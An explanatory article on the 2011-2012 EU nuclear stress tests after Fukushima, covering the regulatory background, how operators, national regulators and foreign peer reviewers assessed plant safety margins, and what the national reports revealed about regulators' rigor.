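# The EU nuclear stress tests after Fukushima: peer review of national regulators, and whether it could follow an AI incident

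## Nuclear regulation in Europe before 2011 and the origin of the stress tests

The EU nuclear stress tests were a safety review of nuclear power plants in 17 European countries, held in 2011 and 2012 after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Plant operators reassessed how their reactors would cope with extreme events. National regulators checked the operators' work, and experts from other countries and from the European Commission, the EU's executive, then reviewed the regulators' reports. Each country regulated its own nuclear plants, and nobody had tried a joint review on this scale before. How much such a review can reveal about a regulator, and whether governments could hold one after a major AI accident, depends partly on who held which powers before 2011 and who wrote the questions.

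### What failed at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup diesel generators. A reactor keeps producing heat long after it shuts down, so its pumps still need power to circulate cooling water. Deutsche Welle reported within the week, in *Nuclear stress what?* (2011), that the batteries, the last reserve, were not enough. The plant also lost its heat sink, the body of water that absorbs its heat, and fuel in three reactors melted.

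Hardly anyone expected a tsunami of that size in Europe. SBS's *Europe casts eye at nuclear safety* reported that in the first days Britain's energy minister pointed out that his country lay outside any seismic zone and ran different types of reactor, and Chancellor Angela Merkel said that German plants had nothing to fear from tremors or tsunamis. Both were talking about the cause of the accident. A river flood or a storm that brings down the grid could just as well start the same sequence of lost power, lost cooling and melted fuel.

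The accident also raised questions about regulators, because the Japanese plant was licensed and officials had accepted its owner's estimates of the waves it might face. The European Commission's October 2012 report on the tests, *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants*, attributed the underestimated tsunami hazard mainly to human, systemic and organisational factors. If this could happen in a rich country with decades of nuclear experience, a European licence was weaker reassurance than it had seemed. The Commission counted 111 EU reactors with more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

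### Who answered for nuclear safety

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which covers civil nuclear energy in Europe, lets the European institutions set basic standards to protect workers and the public from radiation. Until 2002, it was open to dispute whether this power covered reactor safety. That year, the European Court of Justice declined to treat protecting people's health and making the source of radiation safe as separate matters, but it left the licensing of plants to the member states.

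The Commission tried to build on that ruling. In *The Nuclear Safety Framework in the European Union After Fukushima*, Dehousse (2014) describes how the Commission proposed common safety standards for existing plants in 2003, along with a corps of Community inspectors to check on them. National authorities and the industry resisted, and an amended version also failed in 2004. The text that the member states unanimously adopted in 2009 did not include inspectors. Instead, each state would assess its own regulatory system at least every ten years and invite foreign peers to review parts of it.

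That law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), gave the licence holder prime responsibility for safety, which it could not delegate. The national regulator had to have the power to demand proof of compliance, to inspect, and to suspend operation. Oversight at the European level was limited. States had to report to the Commission every three years, starting in 2014. The preamble describes the invited peer reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and leaves each state free to choose which parts of its system the reviewers see.

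This was an established way of thinking in the field. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, the main worldwide treaty, also had no mandatory controls. According to Dehousse, its drafters expected enlightened self-interest and pressure from other states to do more for safety than any outside control. There was also a practical argument for this approach. Engineers built Europe's plants one by one, and the plants meet their safety requirements in different ways, so judging one takes close knowledge of its design and of the people who run it. In *The challenge to harmonise safety requirements*, WENRA, an association of regulators, says that national regulators have this knowledge. The argument is self-serving but largely true, since the Commission had no comparable staff of plant specialists to send.

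Even this limited EU law was not fully in place when the stress tests began. Member states had until 22 July 2011 to write the directive into national law, and twelve missed the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011), published that November. Most of the twelve had no nuclear plants, but Belgium, Slovakia and the United Kingdom did. The same report notes that the EU had no common safety standards or criteria for nuclear plants. A year later, national regulators concluded that no plant in Europe needed to shut for technical reasons. The Commission could only pass on their conclusion, adding that it was "not empowered to make assessments of this nature".

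### Design basis, margin and cliff edge

Without common standards, each regulator decided how large a flood or earthquake its plants had to survive.

Suppose a regulator requires a riverside plant to withstand a flood with a return period of 10,000 years, meaning a flood level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached in any one year. If hydrologists put that level at 6 metres above the normal river level, then 6 metres is the plant's design basis for flooding. The Council of the European Union added a legal definition of "design basis" to the directive in 2014. It covers the conditions and events that designers explicitly took into account so that the safety systems, working as planned, keep any release within authorised limits.

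Now suppose that the emergency diesel generators stand in a building whose door sill is at 7 metres. The plant has a margin of 1 metre between the flood it must withstand and the flood at which a safety function fails. At 6.9 metres the yard is under water but the diesels still run, while at 7.1 metres water pours into the generator room. If the storm has also brought down the grid, the plant then has only its batteries for power. This is called a cliff edge, because a rise of just 20 centimetres causes an emergency. The batteries create a second cliff edge, measured in hours. If they last eight hours, a crew that restores power after seven will probably save the reactor, but may well lose it if the work takes twelve.

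Return periods sound more comforting than they are. Over 40 years of operation, the chance that this one plant meets its 10,000-year flood is about 0.4 percent. But the EU had 58 nuclear sites in 2012. If each of them faced such a hazard, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would meet or exceed its design basis within 40 years would be roughly one in five:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(58 × 40) ≈ 0.21

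In 2011, interim reports by several regulators covered "beyond design-basis" accidents. The European Commission described these as possible accidents that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

The 6 metres are also an estimate, perhaps extrapolated from 150 years of river records to 10,000 years. After a few more wet decades, or with a better method, the estimate for the 10,000-year flood may rise to 6.7 metres, which would reduce the margin from 1 metre to 30 centimetres even though the plant hasn't changed. A periodic safety review, which fully reassesses a plant, including its natural hazards, is an opportunity to detect this. The regulators who supervised the 2012 peer review recommended that every plant in Europe have one at least every ten years.

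### Lax regulators and captured ones

Whether anyone acts on the 6.7 metres depends on the regulator. Regulatory rigor means how much a regulator demands of operators, how much it checks for itself, and how far it enforces its demands. A rigorous regulator would ask for the new calculation, have its own staff redo it, and order a higher sill if the margin looked too small.

A regulator can fall short of that standard for ordinary reasons. Its only hydrologist may be busy with another plant, the national method it relies on may leave out storm surges, or it may lack the legal power to reopen a licence before the next periodic review. None of these is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A captured regulator knows, or avoids finding out, that the 6-metre figure is out of date, and leaves it in place because a new flood wall would cost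 the operator money. Japan's parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the country's own regulator had been captured.

The 2009 nuclear safety directive sets separate requirements for a regulator's independence and for its powers and resources, so a state can meet one and fail the other. States must keep the regulator functionally separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, so that it is free of undue influence. They must also give it the legal powers, staff and money it needs. By 2012 the European Commission considered the rules on independence "minimal", because they would not necessarily stop a government from splitting the regulator's job between several bodies or placing it inside an economics ministry.

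An overstretched regulator and a captured one can publish the same finding, such as that a design basis flood of 6 metres is adequate. Staffing tables and statutes can show that a regulator is short of people or powers, but capture is harder to see. The direction of a regulator's mistakes does not reliably reveal it. A captured regulator would be expected to err in ways that save the operator money, but an overstretched one also tends to borrow the operator's own figures, so its mistakes lean the same way. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More hydrologists will help an overstretched regulator but do very little for a captured one.

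### ENSREG and WENRA

Two bodies brought Europe's nuclear regulators together before Fukushima. They drew on many of the same people but had different origins.

The official group is the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which the Commission set up in 2007 as a "High Level Group" and which took its present name later. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 July 2007* (2007) gives each of the then 27 member states one representative and makes a Commission official an equal member. Austria, which has no nuclear power, therefore has one seat, as does France, which had 58 reactors in 2011. The group was to advise the Commission and help it towards a common understanding and "eventually additional European rules". It could not give orders to anyone, including its own members.

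WENRA, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, is older and belongs to the regulators themselves. The heads of ten national authorities founded it in early 1999, when the EU was preparing to admit countries in central and eastern Europe, some of which had Soviet-designed reactors. Governments were asking their regulators how safe those reactors were, and the regulators wanted to give a common answer. *Western European Nuclear Regulators Association*, a summary by the German reactor safety organisation GRS, describes two resulting reports, which compared the applicants' reactors with Western ones and examined their legal systems and the powers of their regulators. So WENRA began by assessing other countries' regulators, when those countries had strong reasons to accept it.

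WENRA then turned to its own members, whose national rules had developed mostly separately and differed in detail and legal force. In 2005, according to the German Environment Ministry, a WENRA working group published about 300 "reference levels", requirements on 18 safety issues for members to consider adding to their national rules. The issues included staff training, ageing equipment and procedures for severe accidents.

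The method is worth knowing, because much of it came back in 2011. Each country first assessed itself. It checked which levels its own rules already contained and, separately, which ones all of its plants actually met, according to ENSI (2011), the Swiss regulator. The members then went through these self-assessments together and settled on a common verdict for each. WENRA (2011) lists three possible marks:

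- A: the country's requirement already matches the reference level in substance.
- B: there is a difference, but one that can be justified on safety grounds.
- C: there is a difference, and the country should remove it.

Each country's Cs went into a national action plan. WENRA could not enforce the plans, and the only pressure on regulators was that their colleagues knew their Cs. Members aimed to have the levels in their national rules by 2010, which several regulators called ambitious at a 2006 seminar, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Safety at nuclear plants*.

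The work was also political, since the Commission was trying to get common standards into law during the same years. WENRA's chair, Judith Melin of Sweden, said in 2006 that thanks to the regulators' voluntary work "it is not necessary to wait for other initiatives". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Commission thought it could do better than benchmarking. By 2011, Europe's regulators had a working method, habits of cooperation and some practice in acting before the Commission did.

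### From a borrowed phrase to a mandate

The term "stress test" came from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors calculated whether banks would survive a severe downturn. Austria's environment minister, Nikolaus Berlakovich, borrowed the idea for nuclear plants before Günther Oettinger, the EU's energy commissioner, who usually gets the credit. On 13 March, two days after the earthquake, Berlakovich announced that he would ask his EU colleagues for a stress test of nuclear plants like the checks on the banks, SBS reported. He wanted plants to be closed if they failed the test. The next day in Brussels, he said people were asking how secure the reactors around Austria were, and that the answer had to come quickly "to reassure the people", as quoted in Geo.tv's *Europe split over nuclear safety amid Japan crisis*.

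Oettinger took up the idea on 15 March, after an emergency meeting with ministers, regulators and the industry. He promised "a series of stress tests, of very comprehensive tests", according to Deutsche Welle's *Nuclear checks* (2011). A Commission spokeswoman named some criteria (floods, earthquakes, backup power, the type and age of the reactor), but how and when the tests would happen was still to be discussed. A senior inspector at the Finnish regulator told Deutsche Welle that he did not know what the concept meant, and the Czech power company CEZ called it "a political phrase with no meaning". Oettinger hoped that the nuclear tests would be "nearer to reality than the bank stress tests last year", according to Eurasia Review's *Stress Tests For Europe’s Nuclear Power Plants Defined By June*.

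The heads of Europe's nuclear regulators gathered in Helsinki for a WENRA meeting a week later, on 22 and 23 March. Two Frenchmen who were involved recount the events in *Nuclear accidents and developments in nuclear safety and radiation protection*, a history booklet from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority. André-Claude Lacoste, who then chaired ASN, thought that Oettinger "undoubtedly had no idea what they were" but saw the tests as "a good way of bothering the others". Lacoste therefore proposed that the regulators act first by setting up a working group at the meeting and deciding for themselves what a stress test should contain. He compares the process to WENRA's early days, when its members worked out what to require of the eastern candidates.

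The job went to Olivier Gupta, a senior official at ASN who chaired WENRA's working group on reactors. He began the same evening and recalls having only a blank sheet of paper and two words. Because a tsunami like the one at Fukushima was so unlikely in Europe, he set aside the cause of the accident and took the failures themselves as given. Operators would have to assume that a plant had lost all its power and its cooling, then work out how long the crew had before the fuel melted and how far the plant currently was from that point. They could not answer that the event was too improbable to consider.

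Gupta says that everything was finished in about three weeks, and the documents' dates support this. He chaired a drafting meeting on 5 and 6 April, according to ASN's *Preparation of specifications for the French audit and European stress tests* (2011). WENRA's proposal, *“Stress tests” specifications* (2011), is dated 21 April on its first page and 12 April at the foot of the other pages. It defines a stress test as a "targeted reassessment" of each plant's safety margins, prompted by the Fukushima accident. Operators were to look for cliff edges, and the proposal gives two examples: the point at which rising water starts to flood plant rooms and the point at which batteries run out.

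The EU's energy ministers met the day before the Helsinki meeting opened and invited ENSREG "and other relevant bodies" to define the tests, according to the press release for the Council of the European Union's *Extraordinary Council meeting* (2011). Gupta's memory is therefore less reliable when he says of Helsinki that "Nobody had asked anything of us". WENRA (2011) said on 23 March that its task force was responding to the ministers' discussions and that the result would go to ENSREG. The regulators had not waited to be asked by name, but they knew of the ministers' request. It is a fair guess, though neither man puts it this way, that they also preferred their own draft to one from the Commission, after eight years of argument over who should set Europe's standards.

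The formal mandate came on 24 and 25 March, when the European Council, the meeting of the EU's heads of state and government, called for a review of all EU nuclear plants. It asked ENSREG and the Commission to work out the scope and method as soon as possible, and named WENRA as a source of expertise. The assessments were to be carried out by independent national authorities "and through peer review", and the results were to be public. The leaders would look at first findings by the end of the year. Peer review was a new element, which the press release on the energy ministers' meeting days earlier had not mentioned.

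Politicians and regulators had different exercises in mind. As the summit closed, President Nicolas Sarkozy told reporters that any reactor that did not pass would close, according to *EU fixes post-Japan nuclear safety overhaul* (Spillmann, 2011). WENRA's draft, however, set no pass mark. Operators would report distances and times, and each country would decide on any measures that might follow. Most of the draft's 13 pages were questions to operators. Only a few lines covered how regulators would examine one another, the part that later attracted the most attention. Regulators would need to interact and could discuss their results in seminars.

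In the account of the Helsinki initiative by WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, Austria had a good idea without concrete plans, and "the nuclear establishment, namely WENRA" hijacked it. The facts fit this account about as well as they fit Lacoste's. The people whose past decisions were under suspicion did write the questions, and they partly protected those decisions. Their draft excluded any reassessment of whether the installed safety systems would perform as designed, on the ground that licensing had already dealt with that. Yet it also required every operator to justify its plant's design basis, say whether it was still adequate, and list the known ways in which the plant fell short of its licence. A body that wanted only to protect its members would hardly have asked for that in a document meant for publication. Nobody else in Europe had a usable alternative ready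 in April 2011.

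## How the stress tests and the peer review worked

WENRA had a draft ready by 21 April 2011, but the regulators and the European Commission argued for another five weeks before they had a final text. They disagreed about which causes of an accident to include. Countries with nuclear plants wanted to limit the tests to natural disasters, while Commissioner Oettinger also wanted to cover terrorism, cyber-attacks and plane crashes. An ENSREG meeting on 12 May ended without agreement. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported a "power struggle" in *Stress tests* (2011), and wrote in *Oettinger intransigent on stress tests* (2011) that on 24 May Oettinger still seemed unwilling to give way.

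By the next day both sides had signed an agreement that operators would analyse a loss of power and cooling whatever the cause, while a separate group of governments would deal with attacks. ASN announced that the signing came once the Commission "had rallied to the position of the Safety Regulators". ASN was a party to the dispute, but the trade press read the result similarly. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* remarked on the "finely-tuned language" with which Oettinger's staff still linked the tests to terrorism.

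According to ASN, the main additions to WENRA's draft were a timetable, transparency rules and a peer review procedure. The regulators also narrowed the draft's exclusion of installed safety systems. The Belgian regulator FANC's version, *Belgian “Stress tests” specifications* (2011), required operators to re-examine their assumptions about how those systems would perform.

Countries could go further than the common text. Belgium added terrorist attacks, and France included all its nuclear facilities as well as human and organisational factors. Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands looked at aircraft crashes, according to the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012).

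### The questions to operators

In the stress tests, operators of nuclear plants in 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine reported on their own plants, and two rounds of reviewers then checked the reports. Lithuania took part although it had closed its last reactor in 2009, because large amounts of spent fuel remained at the site.

Counts of the reactors differ. The Commission's list, reproduced in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), has 145 reactors in the EU, including two Lithuanian units being decommissioned and eight German units that shut down after Fukushima. Switzerland's five and Ukraine's 15 bring the total to 165. Lower totals, such as the 143 in reports from May 2011, cover only working reactors in the EU.

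All operators answered questions on natural hazards, the loss of power and cooling, and severe accident management. The riverside plant in the earlier example has a design basis flood of 6 metres, a generator room that floods at 7 metres, and batteries that last eight hours.

On natural hazards, its operator would first justify the 6 metres by giving the return period, the past floods behind the estimate and the age of the data. Then it would consider progressively higher water levels and report which building would flood first, at what level severe damage to the fuel would become unavoidable, and what changes would raise that level. Operators answered the same questions for earthquakes, and a shorter set for storms, heavy rain and earthquakes that cause floods, for instance by breaking a dam.

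For the second topic, the cause no longer mattered. Operators took away the plant's defences one after another and reported how many hours remained at each stage:

1. The grid fails, and stays down for several days.
2. The ordinary backup generators fail as well.
3. Any other backup source fails, which leaves only the batteries.
4. In a separate sequence, the plant loses its main heat sink and then any alternative one.
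5. Finally, the plant loses its main heat sink and its power supply together.

FANC told Belgian operators to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for the first 72 hours, and no light portable equipment for the first 24. The riverside plant's batteries would run out after eight hours, so its crew would have to rely on equipment already on site for the next 16 hours before they could count on even a small generator from outside.

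The last topic was severe accident management, which covers the equipment, procedures and training for limiting an accident once the fuel is about to melt or has melted. Operators described what they could do before fuel damage, after it, and after molten fuel had broken through the reactor vessel. They also explained how they would protect the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, from hydrogen explosions and excess pressure, and how they would keep the spent fuel pools cool.

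WENRA required operators to assume the least favourable operating state that their rules allowed, and an accident that struck every reactor and fuel pool on the site at once. The standard of evidence was less strict. Nobody could finish new engineering studies in five months, so operators could use engineering judgement where no study existed. But they had to label each document they relied on as validated during licensing, checked only under the operator's own quality assurance programme, or neither. The labels gave a regulator some idea of how much of a claimed margin depended on checked work.

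The larger weakness was that operators answered the same questions without a common method. The European Commission noted in November 2011 that each national regulator was responsible for the methods of investigation. Two plants could both report a flood margin of 1 metre, one from a detailed model and the other from an engineer's estimate, and the figures would look the same in a table.

### From operator to regulator

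Operators began their assessments by 1 June 2011 and had five months to finish them. They went first because they held the plant data and, under EU law, had prime responsibility for safety. In *Developing stress tests to improve the resilience of critical infrastructures*, a 2014 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Galbusera, Giannopoulos and Ward call it evident that operators gain by overestimating their safety margins, since a plant that can already withstand a shock needs little new investment. They therefore consider the peer review a cornerstone of the exercise. Their own institution provided the secretariat for that review, but their point about incentives is hard to dispute.

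National regulators then had two months to check the operators' final reports, demand further measures and write a national report. Operators had already sent them progress reports in mid-August.

| Date | Days after the accident | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2011 | 74 | ENSREG and the Commission agree on the specification |
| 31 October 2011 | 234 | Operators submit their final reports |
| 31 December 2011 | 295 | Regulators submit their national reports |
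| 26 April 2012 | 412 | ENSREG endorses the peer review report |
| 4 October 2012 | 573 | The Commission publishes its own conclusions |

Each regulator assessed its operators in a national report, which foreign experts then used as their main evidence for judging the regulator. These two uses were in tension, because a problem the regulator had overlooked would also be missing from the report. The experts could find such a gap only by noticing the omission, comparing the report with other countries' reports, or going back to the operators' own documents.

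### The peer review, stage by stage

In May 2011 the plan was for teams of seven to review the national reports one after another, with two permanent members to keep the standard consistent across countries. By October ENSREG had replaced this with a review in two rounds, first by topic and then by country. The change made countries easier to compare, because the same specialists would assess every country on a given topic.

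ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), written by the Peer Review Board, describes a rehearsal of the review in Luxembourg on 7 and 8 December, before the national reports were due. Britain, Germany and Finland each volunteered a draft chapter on one topic, and the organisers tested the process on the combined chapters. They adjusted several steps and concluded that the timetable was "very ambitious" but achievable.

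The desktop review ran from 1 to 20 January 2012. Every expert could see all 17 national reports, and at least three experts read each one. The experts sent more than 2,000 written questions, which the secretariat grouped and passed to the regulators.

The reviewers met in Luxembourg from 5 to 17 February in three teams, one for each topic, with about 23 members each. Three countries a day presented their reports. Every national delegation had to appear before all three teams and answer both the written questions and new ones raised at the meeting. The teams discussed each country until they reached a consensus, then drafted 17 country reports, each listing the points still open. ENSREG's summary gives the number of reviewers as over 70, but its list has 80 names. *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), by ENSREG and the European Commission, also gives 80 for the whole review. The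 Commission's figure of "around 90 experts" at the Luxembourg meetings probably includes some of the observers from outside the EU.

In March six teams of eight visited the 17 countries, so most teams went to three. Each team had a leader, a rapporteur and two reviewers for each topic, and had three or four days in each country to settle the open points. The team questioned the regulator's staff and visited one plant of its choice. According to the European Commission, the sites visited had 43 reactor units, about 30 percent of all those in operation. That figure counts every unit on a site, so it overstates how many reactors the teams could inspect in the part of each trip they spent at the plant.

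The Board, chaired by Philippe Jamet of France, supervised all this and wrote the overall report, with the 17 country reports as annexes. Modern Power Systems reported that representatives of every country except Austria, which abstained, endorsed the report in April 2012.

How deep could such a review go? Its chairman, Jamet (2012), in *The European stress tests, peer review and follow-up actions*, put the total effort for the tests and the review at about 500 person-years. The foreign reviewers' share was small. Suppose that all 80 read full time for the 15 working days of the desktop review, that all of them worked 12 days in Luxembourg, and that eight people spent four days in each country. That comes to

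80 × 15 + 80 × 12 + 17 × 8 × 4 = 2,704 person-days,

or about 12 person-years, roughly 2.5 percent of the total. The sum leaves out travel, drafting and the Board's own work, but doubling it would not change the picture. The Board itself wrote that the review could not verify everything and could not replace the more detailed work of national regulators. It also called the review an exceptional exercise that countries could not repeat often.

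### Who chose the reviewers

Several rules protected the reviewers' independence. Nobody reviewed their own country, either in Luxembourg or on the visits. The regulator under review could comment on the draft country report, but the visiting team decided the final text. ENSREG also asked regulators to give the teams all necessary information, subject to security clearance.

Governments and regulators had a good deal of influence over who joined the visiting review teams. Each EU country, Switzerland, Ukraine and the Commission could nominate one expert per topic, and each decided for itself what qualifications were enough. The secretariat assembled the teams from these nominees, partly according to which countries the member states wanted to review. The Board and the host country then had to confirm each team. Giving the host a say can be reasonable, for instance if a proposed reviewer has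 worked for a competitor of the local operator, but it also lets a regulator avoid a reviewer known to be difficult.

The reviewers also came from a small pool. Six of the Board's eight members were from countries under review, and most of the other reviewers were regulators whose own reports were being reviewed that same month. A Spanish reviewer who was hard on Belgium in February might meet a Belgian reviewer in Madrid in March.

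Reviewers from states without nuclear plants and from the Commission had less reason to be polite to the regulators under review. Austria, one of the non-nuclear states, had a member on the Board. The Commission had 13 experts in the review and supplied two members of every visiting team, including the rapporteur.

Countries took part voluntarily and could not fail. The reviewers checked whether each national report followed the specification, looked for important problems the report had missed, and identified strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements. They made recommendations but gave no grades. In this respect the review was milder than WENRA's earlier comparison of national rules, in which regulators had graded one another. Grades would have been hard to defend because the specification set no minimum margin and regulators used different methods. But without grades, newspaper readers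 in 2012 could not easily tell whether the reviewers thought a regulator was good or merely adequate.

### What 2,014 questions can show

An ENSREG annex counts the written questions from January 2012 by who asked and who received them. It is the closest thing to raw data on how the reviewers behaved. The table lists some of the annex's figures alongside the Commission's reactor counts.

| Country or body | Reactors | Questions received | Questions asked |
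|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1 | 139 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 90 | 128 |
| Belgium | 7 | 174 | 118 |
| Spain | 8 | 175 | 126 |
| Sweden | 10 | 120 | 7 |
| Ukraine | 15 | 88 | 175 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 120 | 45 |
| France | 58 | 144 | 108 |
| Austria | 0 | – | 147 |
| European Commission | – | – | 399 |

People with no working reactors of their own to defend wrote more than a third of the 2,014 questions. The Commission's experts asked 399 (about 20 percent), and states without operating nuclear plants asked 338 (about 17 percent), including 147 from Austria. The 338 include 16 from Croatia, which was officially an observer, and leave out 27 from Lithuania, whose reactors had closed.

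No country escaped attention at this stage either. The totals per country ranged from 62 for Lithuania to 175 for Spain, with an average of just under 118. None of the larger nuclear countries had an unusually low total, as one probably would have if the reviewers had quietly agreed to spare it.

Reviewers worked from one national report per country, so the number of questions per reactor is a poor measure of how closely they examined each plant. France received 144 questions for 58 reactors, about 2.5 each, while Slovenia received 139 for its only reactor. Countries with many reactors tended to describe types of plant and leave the details to the operators' reports, and one good question about a French design could apply to twenty or more reactors. Reviewers still had far less time per reactor for France than for Slovenia.

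The number of questions a country asked is also a poor measure of its rigor. Sweden's three reviewers asked seven written questions, but one of them led the team on the loss of power and cooling and may have asked his questions aloud in Luxembourg, where nobody counted them. Small states such as Denmark and Ireland sent one reviewer each, so their totals were bound to be low. A count also gives a request to explain an abbreviation the same weight as a challenge to a flood estimate. A vague report will attract more questions than a clear one, regardless of the condition of the plants it describes.

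The breakdown by topic is the best reason to be cautious about the question counts. Severe accident management drew 931 questions, the loss of power and cooling 587, and natural hazards only 422. Yet the Board later said that the national reports had handled the margins against natural hazards worst. Perhaps readers find less to ask about in a chapter with few calculations. The annex doesn't show who questioned whom, so we can't tell from it whether Austria concentrated on its neighbours, or whether nuclear countries were lenient with one another.

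### What the public could see

Nuclear regulators had rarely worked this openly across borders. All 17 national reports appeared in English on ENSREG's website, most of them also in the national language, and the peer review reports followed. ENSREG could only recommend that operators publish their own reports. In April 2012 it wrote that many had done so, and by October the European Commission said all the operators' reports were online.

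Members of the public could post questions for the reviewers on a website from 1 to 20 January, or ask them in person at a meeting in Brussels on 17 January. They raised far more at the meeting than on the website. They asked about emergency plans for areas outside the plants, aircraft crashes, public involvement and the review itself, and some doubted its independence. The organisers published a summary with answers and sent comments on particular plants to the relevant national regulator. According to the Board, comments at the meeting influenced the structure of its final report.

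The schedule gave outsiders little chance to influence the peer review. They had three weeks in January to read 17 technical reports, while the reviewers, who had much more background, were doing their own reading. A second public meeting, planned for 8 May, came after ENSREG had endorsed the Board's report. Comments made there were too late for the peer review, but they could still reach the Commission before it wrote its conclusions.

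### The separate track for security

The Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security dealt with terrorism and sabotage. The member states set it up in July 2011 with their own experts and the European Commission. The Commission explained that these topics went to a separate group because few of Europe's nuclear safety regulators were responsible for security, and most countries divided that work among several bodies.

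The group sent governments a questionnaire about their laws, the threats they planned for, their security culture and their emergency planning. It then discussed five themes: physical protection, deliberate aircraft crashes, cyber-attacks, emergency planning, and exercises and training. It did not examine individual plants, and no foreign team checked the answers on site. Its May 2012 report gave general advice, such as to ratify an amended treaty on protecting nuclear material and to regularly invite security missions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body.

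Galbusera and colleagues conclude that this was "not really a stress test" in the strict sense, and compare it to a table-top review of methods. Some secrecy was unavoidable, since a published list of a plant's weak points would help an attacker. But foreign inspectors with clearance could have visited plants without publishing what they found.

### The extra visits and the Commission's own report

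The Commission had planned to present the final results to the EU's leaders in June 2012. On the day the peer review report came out, Oettinger announced further plant visits and more analysis. "Soundness is more important than timing," he said, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012). The joint statement that ENSREG and the Commission issued at the same time gave the visits less emphasis, putting "additional site visits as agreed" last in a list of planned actions.

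Review teams visited eight sites in six countries in September, including three in France that are close to a border: Chooz, Cattenom and Fessenheim. The European Commission wanted to see more types of reactor, discuss the planned improvements, and "alleviate concerns" about plants near other member states. The French regulator, ASN, called them follow-up visits in its *Action plan further to the European stress tests* (2012), meant to see how it was putting the agreed measures into practice. The Commission's account implies that the March visits had left something out, while ASN's implies that the review was complete and this was the next stage. The Commission and ASN don't seem to have fought over the visits in public, but the choice of border plants suggests that neighbouring countries' worries counted for at least as much as any technical gap.

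After September, the Commission reported that reviewers had visited sites with 54 of the EU's 145 reactors (37 percent) and had seen every type in operation. The 54 is not directly comparable with the 43 from March, because the earlier visits also included Switzerland and Ukraine. World Nuclear News had reported visits to 34 sites by April, which does not match ENSREG's account of one plant per country.

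The dispute became public with the Commission's report of 4 October. ENSREG's reviewers had written about each country separately, but the Commission compared countries with one another, as the trade journal NS Energy pointed out, and counted how many reactors fell short of particular standards. ASN objected the next day that neither it nor the other regulators had been involved. It did not know the method or who had done the work, and it complained that the Commission had ignored important recommendations, including those on accidents at several reactors on one site and on emergency help from outside.

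## What the national reports and plant visits showed about regulators

The 17 national reports differed widely, but many of the differences had nothing to do with how strict a regulator was.

### Why the national reports differed

Some differences came from geography and reactor design. According to ENSREG, the fuel in a large pressurised water reactor, the most common type in Europe, starts to overheat one to four hours after the reactor loses both the grid and its generators, if the crew does nothing. Most of Britain's reactors use gas for cooling and heat up so slowly that their crews would have more than ten hours. At Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, where the core cooling systems run on electricity, the European Commission put the time at 30 to 40 minutes. Because these times depend mostly on design, it is fairer to judge the regulators by how they responded.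 The Finnish regulator, STUK, told Olkiluoto's operator to submit a plan and a timetable for cooling the reactors without the grid or generators.

Other differences came from the methods operators used. Operators typically reported the design battery life of one to three hours, but some had tested their batteries and found six to nine hours more realistic. Two plants with identical batteries could therefore report very different times.

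National law also limited regulators, who can press for better rules but usually can't enforce rules that don't exist. Six plants in northern Germany had no instruments to record earthquakes on site, and German rules did not require any there. According to Romania Insider's *Romania's nuclear security evaluation lacks enough info on earthquake risks*, Romania did not yet require an analysis of severe accidents when licensing reactors already in operation. Few countries legally required an assessment of how a plant would cope beyond its design basis.

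The clearest sign of a regulator's rigor in the reports is whether it made its operators do what the common specification asked. All 17 regulators worked to the same deadlines and from the same text, which most of them had helped to agree on. No regulator could blame local geology or national law for failing to ask an operator what would happen if the water rose another metre. The comparison is imperfect, because some regulators had more reactors to cover or fewer staff than others.

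### Floods, earthquakes and extreme weather

Nearly every country did what the specification asked on the loss of power and cooling, and the Peer Review Board described several of those chapters as being in "outstanding detail". Countries did much worse in their assessments of natural hazards.

For floods, the specification explicitly required operators to assess water levels step by step above the design basis. The Board told ENSREG that only a small number of countries did this. Many argued instead that a flood above the design basis was too rare to evaluate, which was very close to the kind of answer Gupta's drafting group had tried to rule out. In the earlier example of the riverside plant, an operator who stops at the 6-metre design flood would not report that the diesel generators flood at 7 metres.

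The Board accepted the argument for sites where geography makes a higher flood practically impossible. The Hungarian plant at Paks, for example, stands above the highest level the Danube could reach even if a dam broke. For all other sites, the Board recommended that regulators consider having the exercise done. Many of the countries that had skipped it still listed some flood improvements, such as raising the openings of protected rooms, after what the Board called "subjective consideration". Some of these improvements were surely worthwhile, but an operator who doesn't know where water would get in first may well protect the wrong openings.

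Engineers have two established ways to assess earthquake risk beyond the design basis. In a seismic margin assessment, they estimate how much shaking each vital component can survive, which identifies the weakest point in the systems that shut down and cool the reactor. In a seismic probabilistic safety analysis, they combine such estimates with the likelihood of earthquakes of each strength. Nearly half of the 17 countries had done neither. They cited generic margins, the general observation that designers build in reserves, so a plant is probably stronger than its licence requires. This is likely true of most plants, but it does not identify which pipe or relay would fail first, so, as the Board noted, it gave no basis for choosing improvements.

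The assessments of extreme weather were weaker still. Most countries could justify their design basis for floods and earthquakes, but their design basis for storms, snow, heat and cold was often unclear. Some relied on recent weather records, which fell short of good practice, and the Board found little evidence that anyone had assessed margins.

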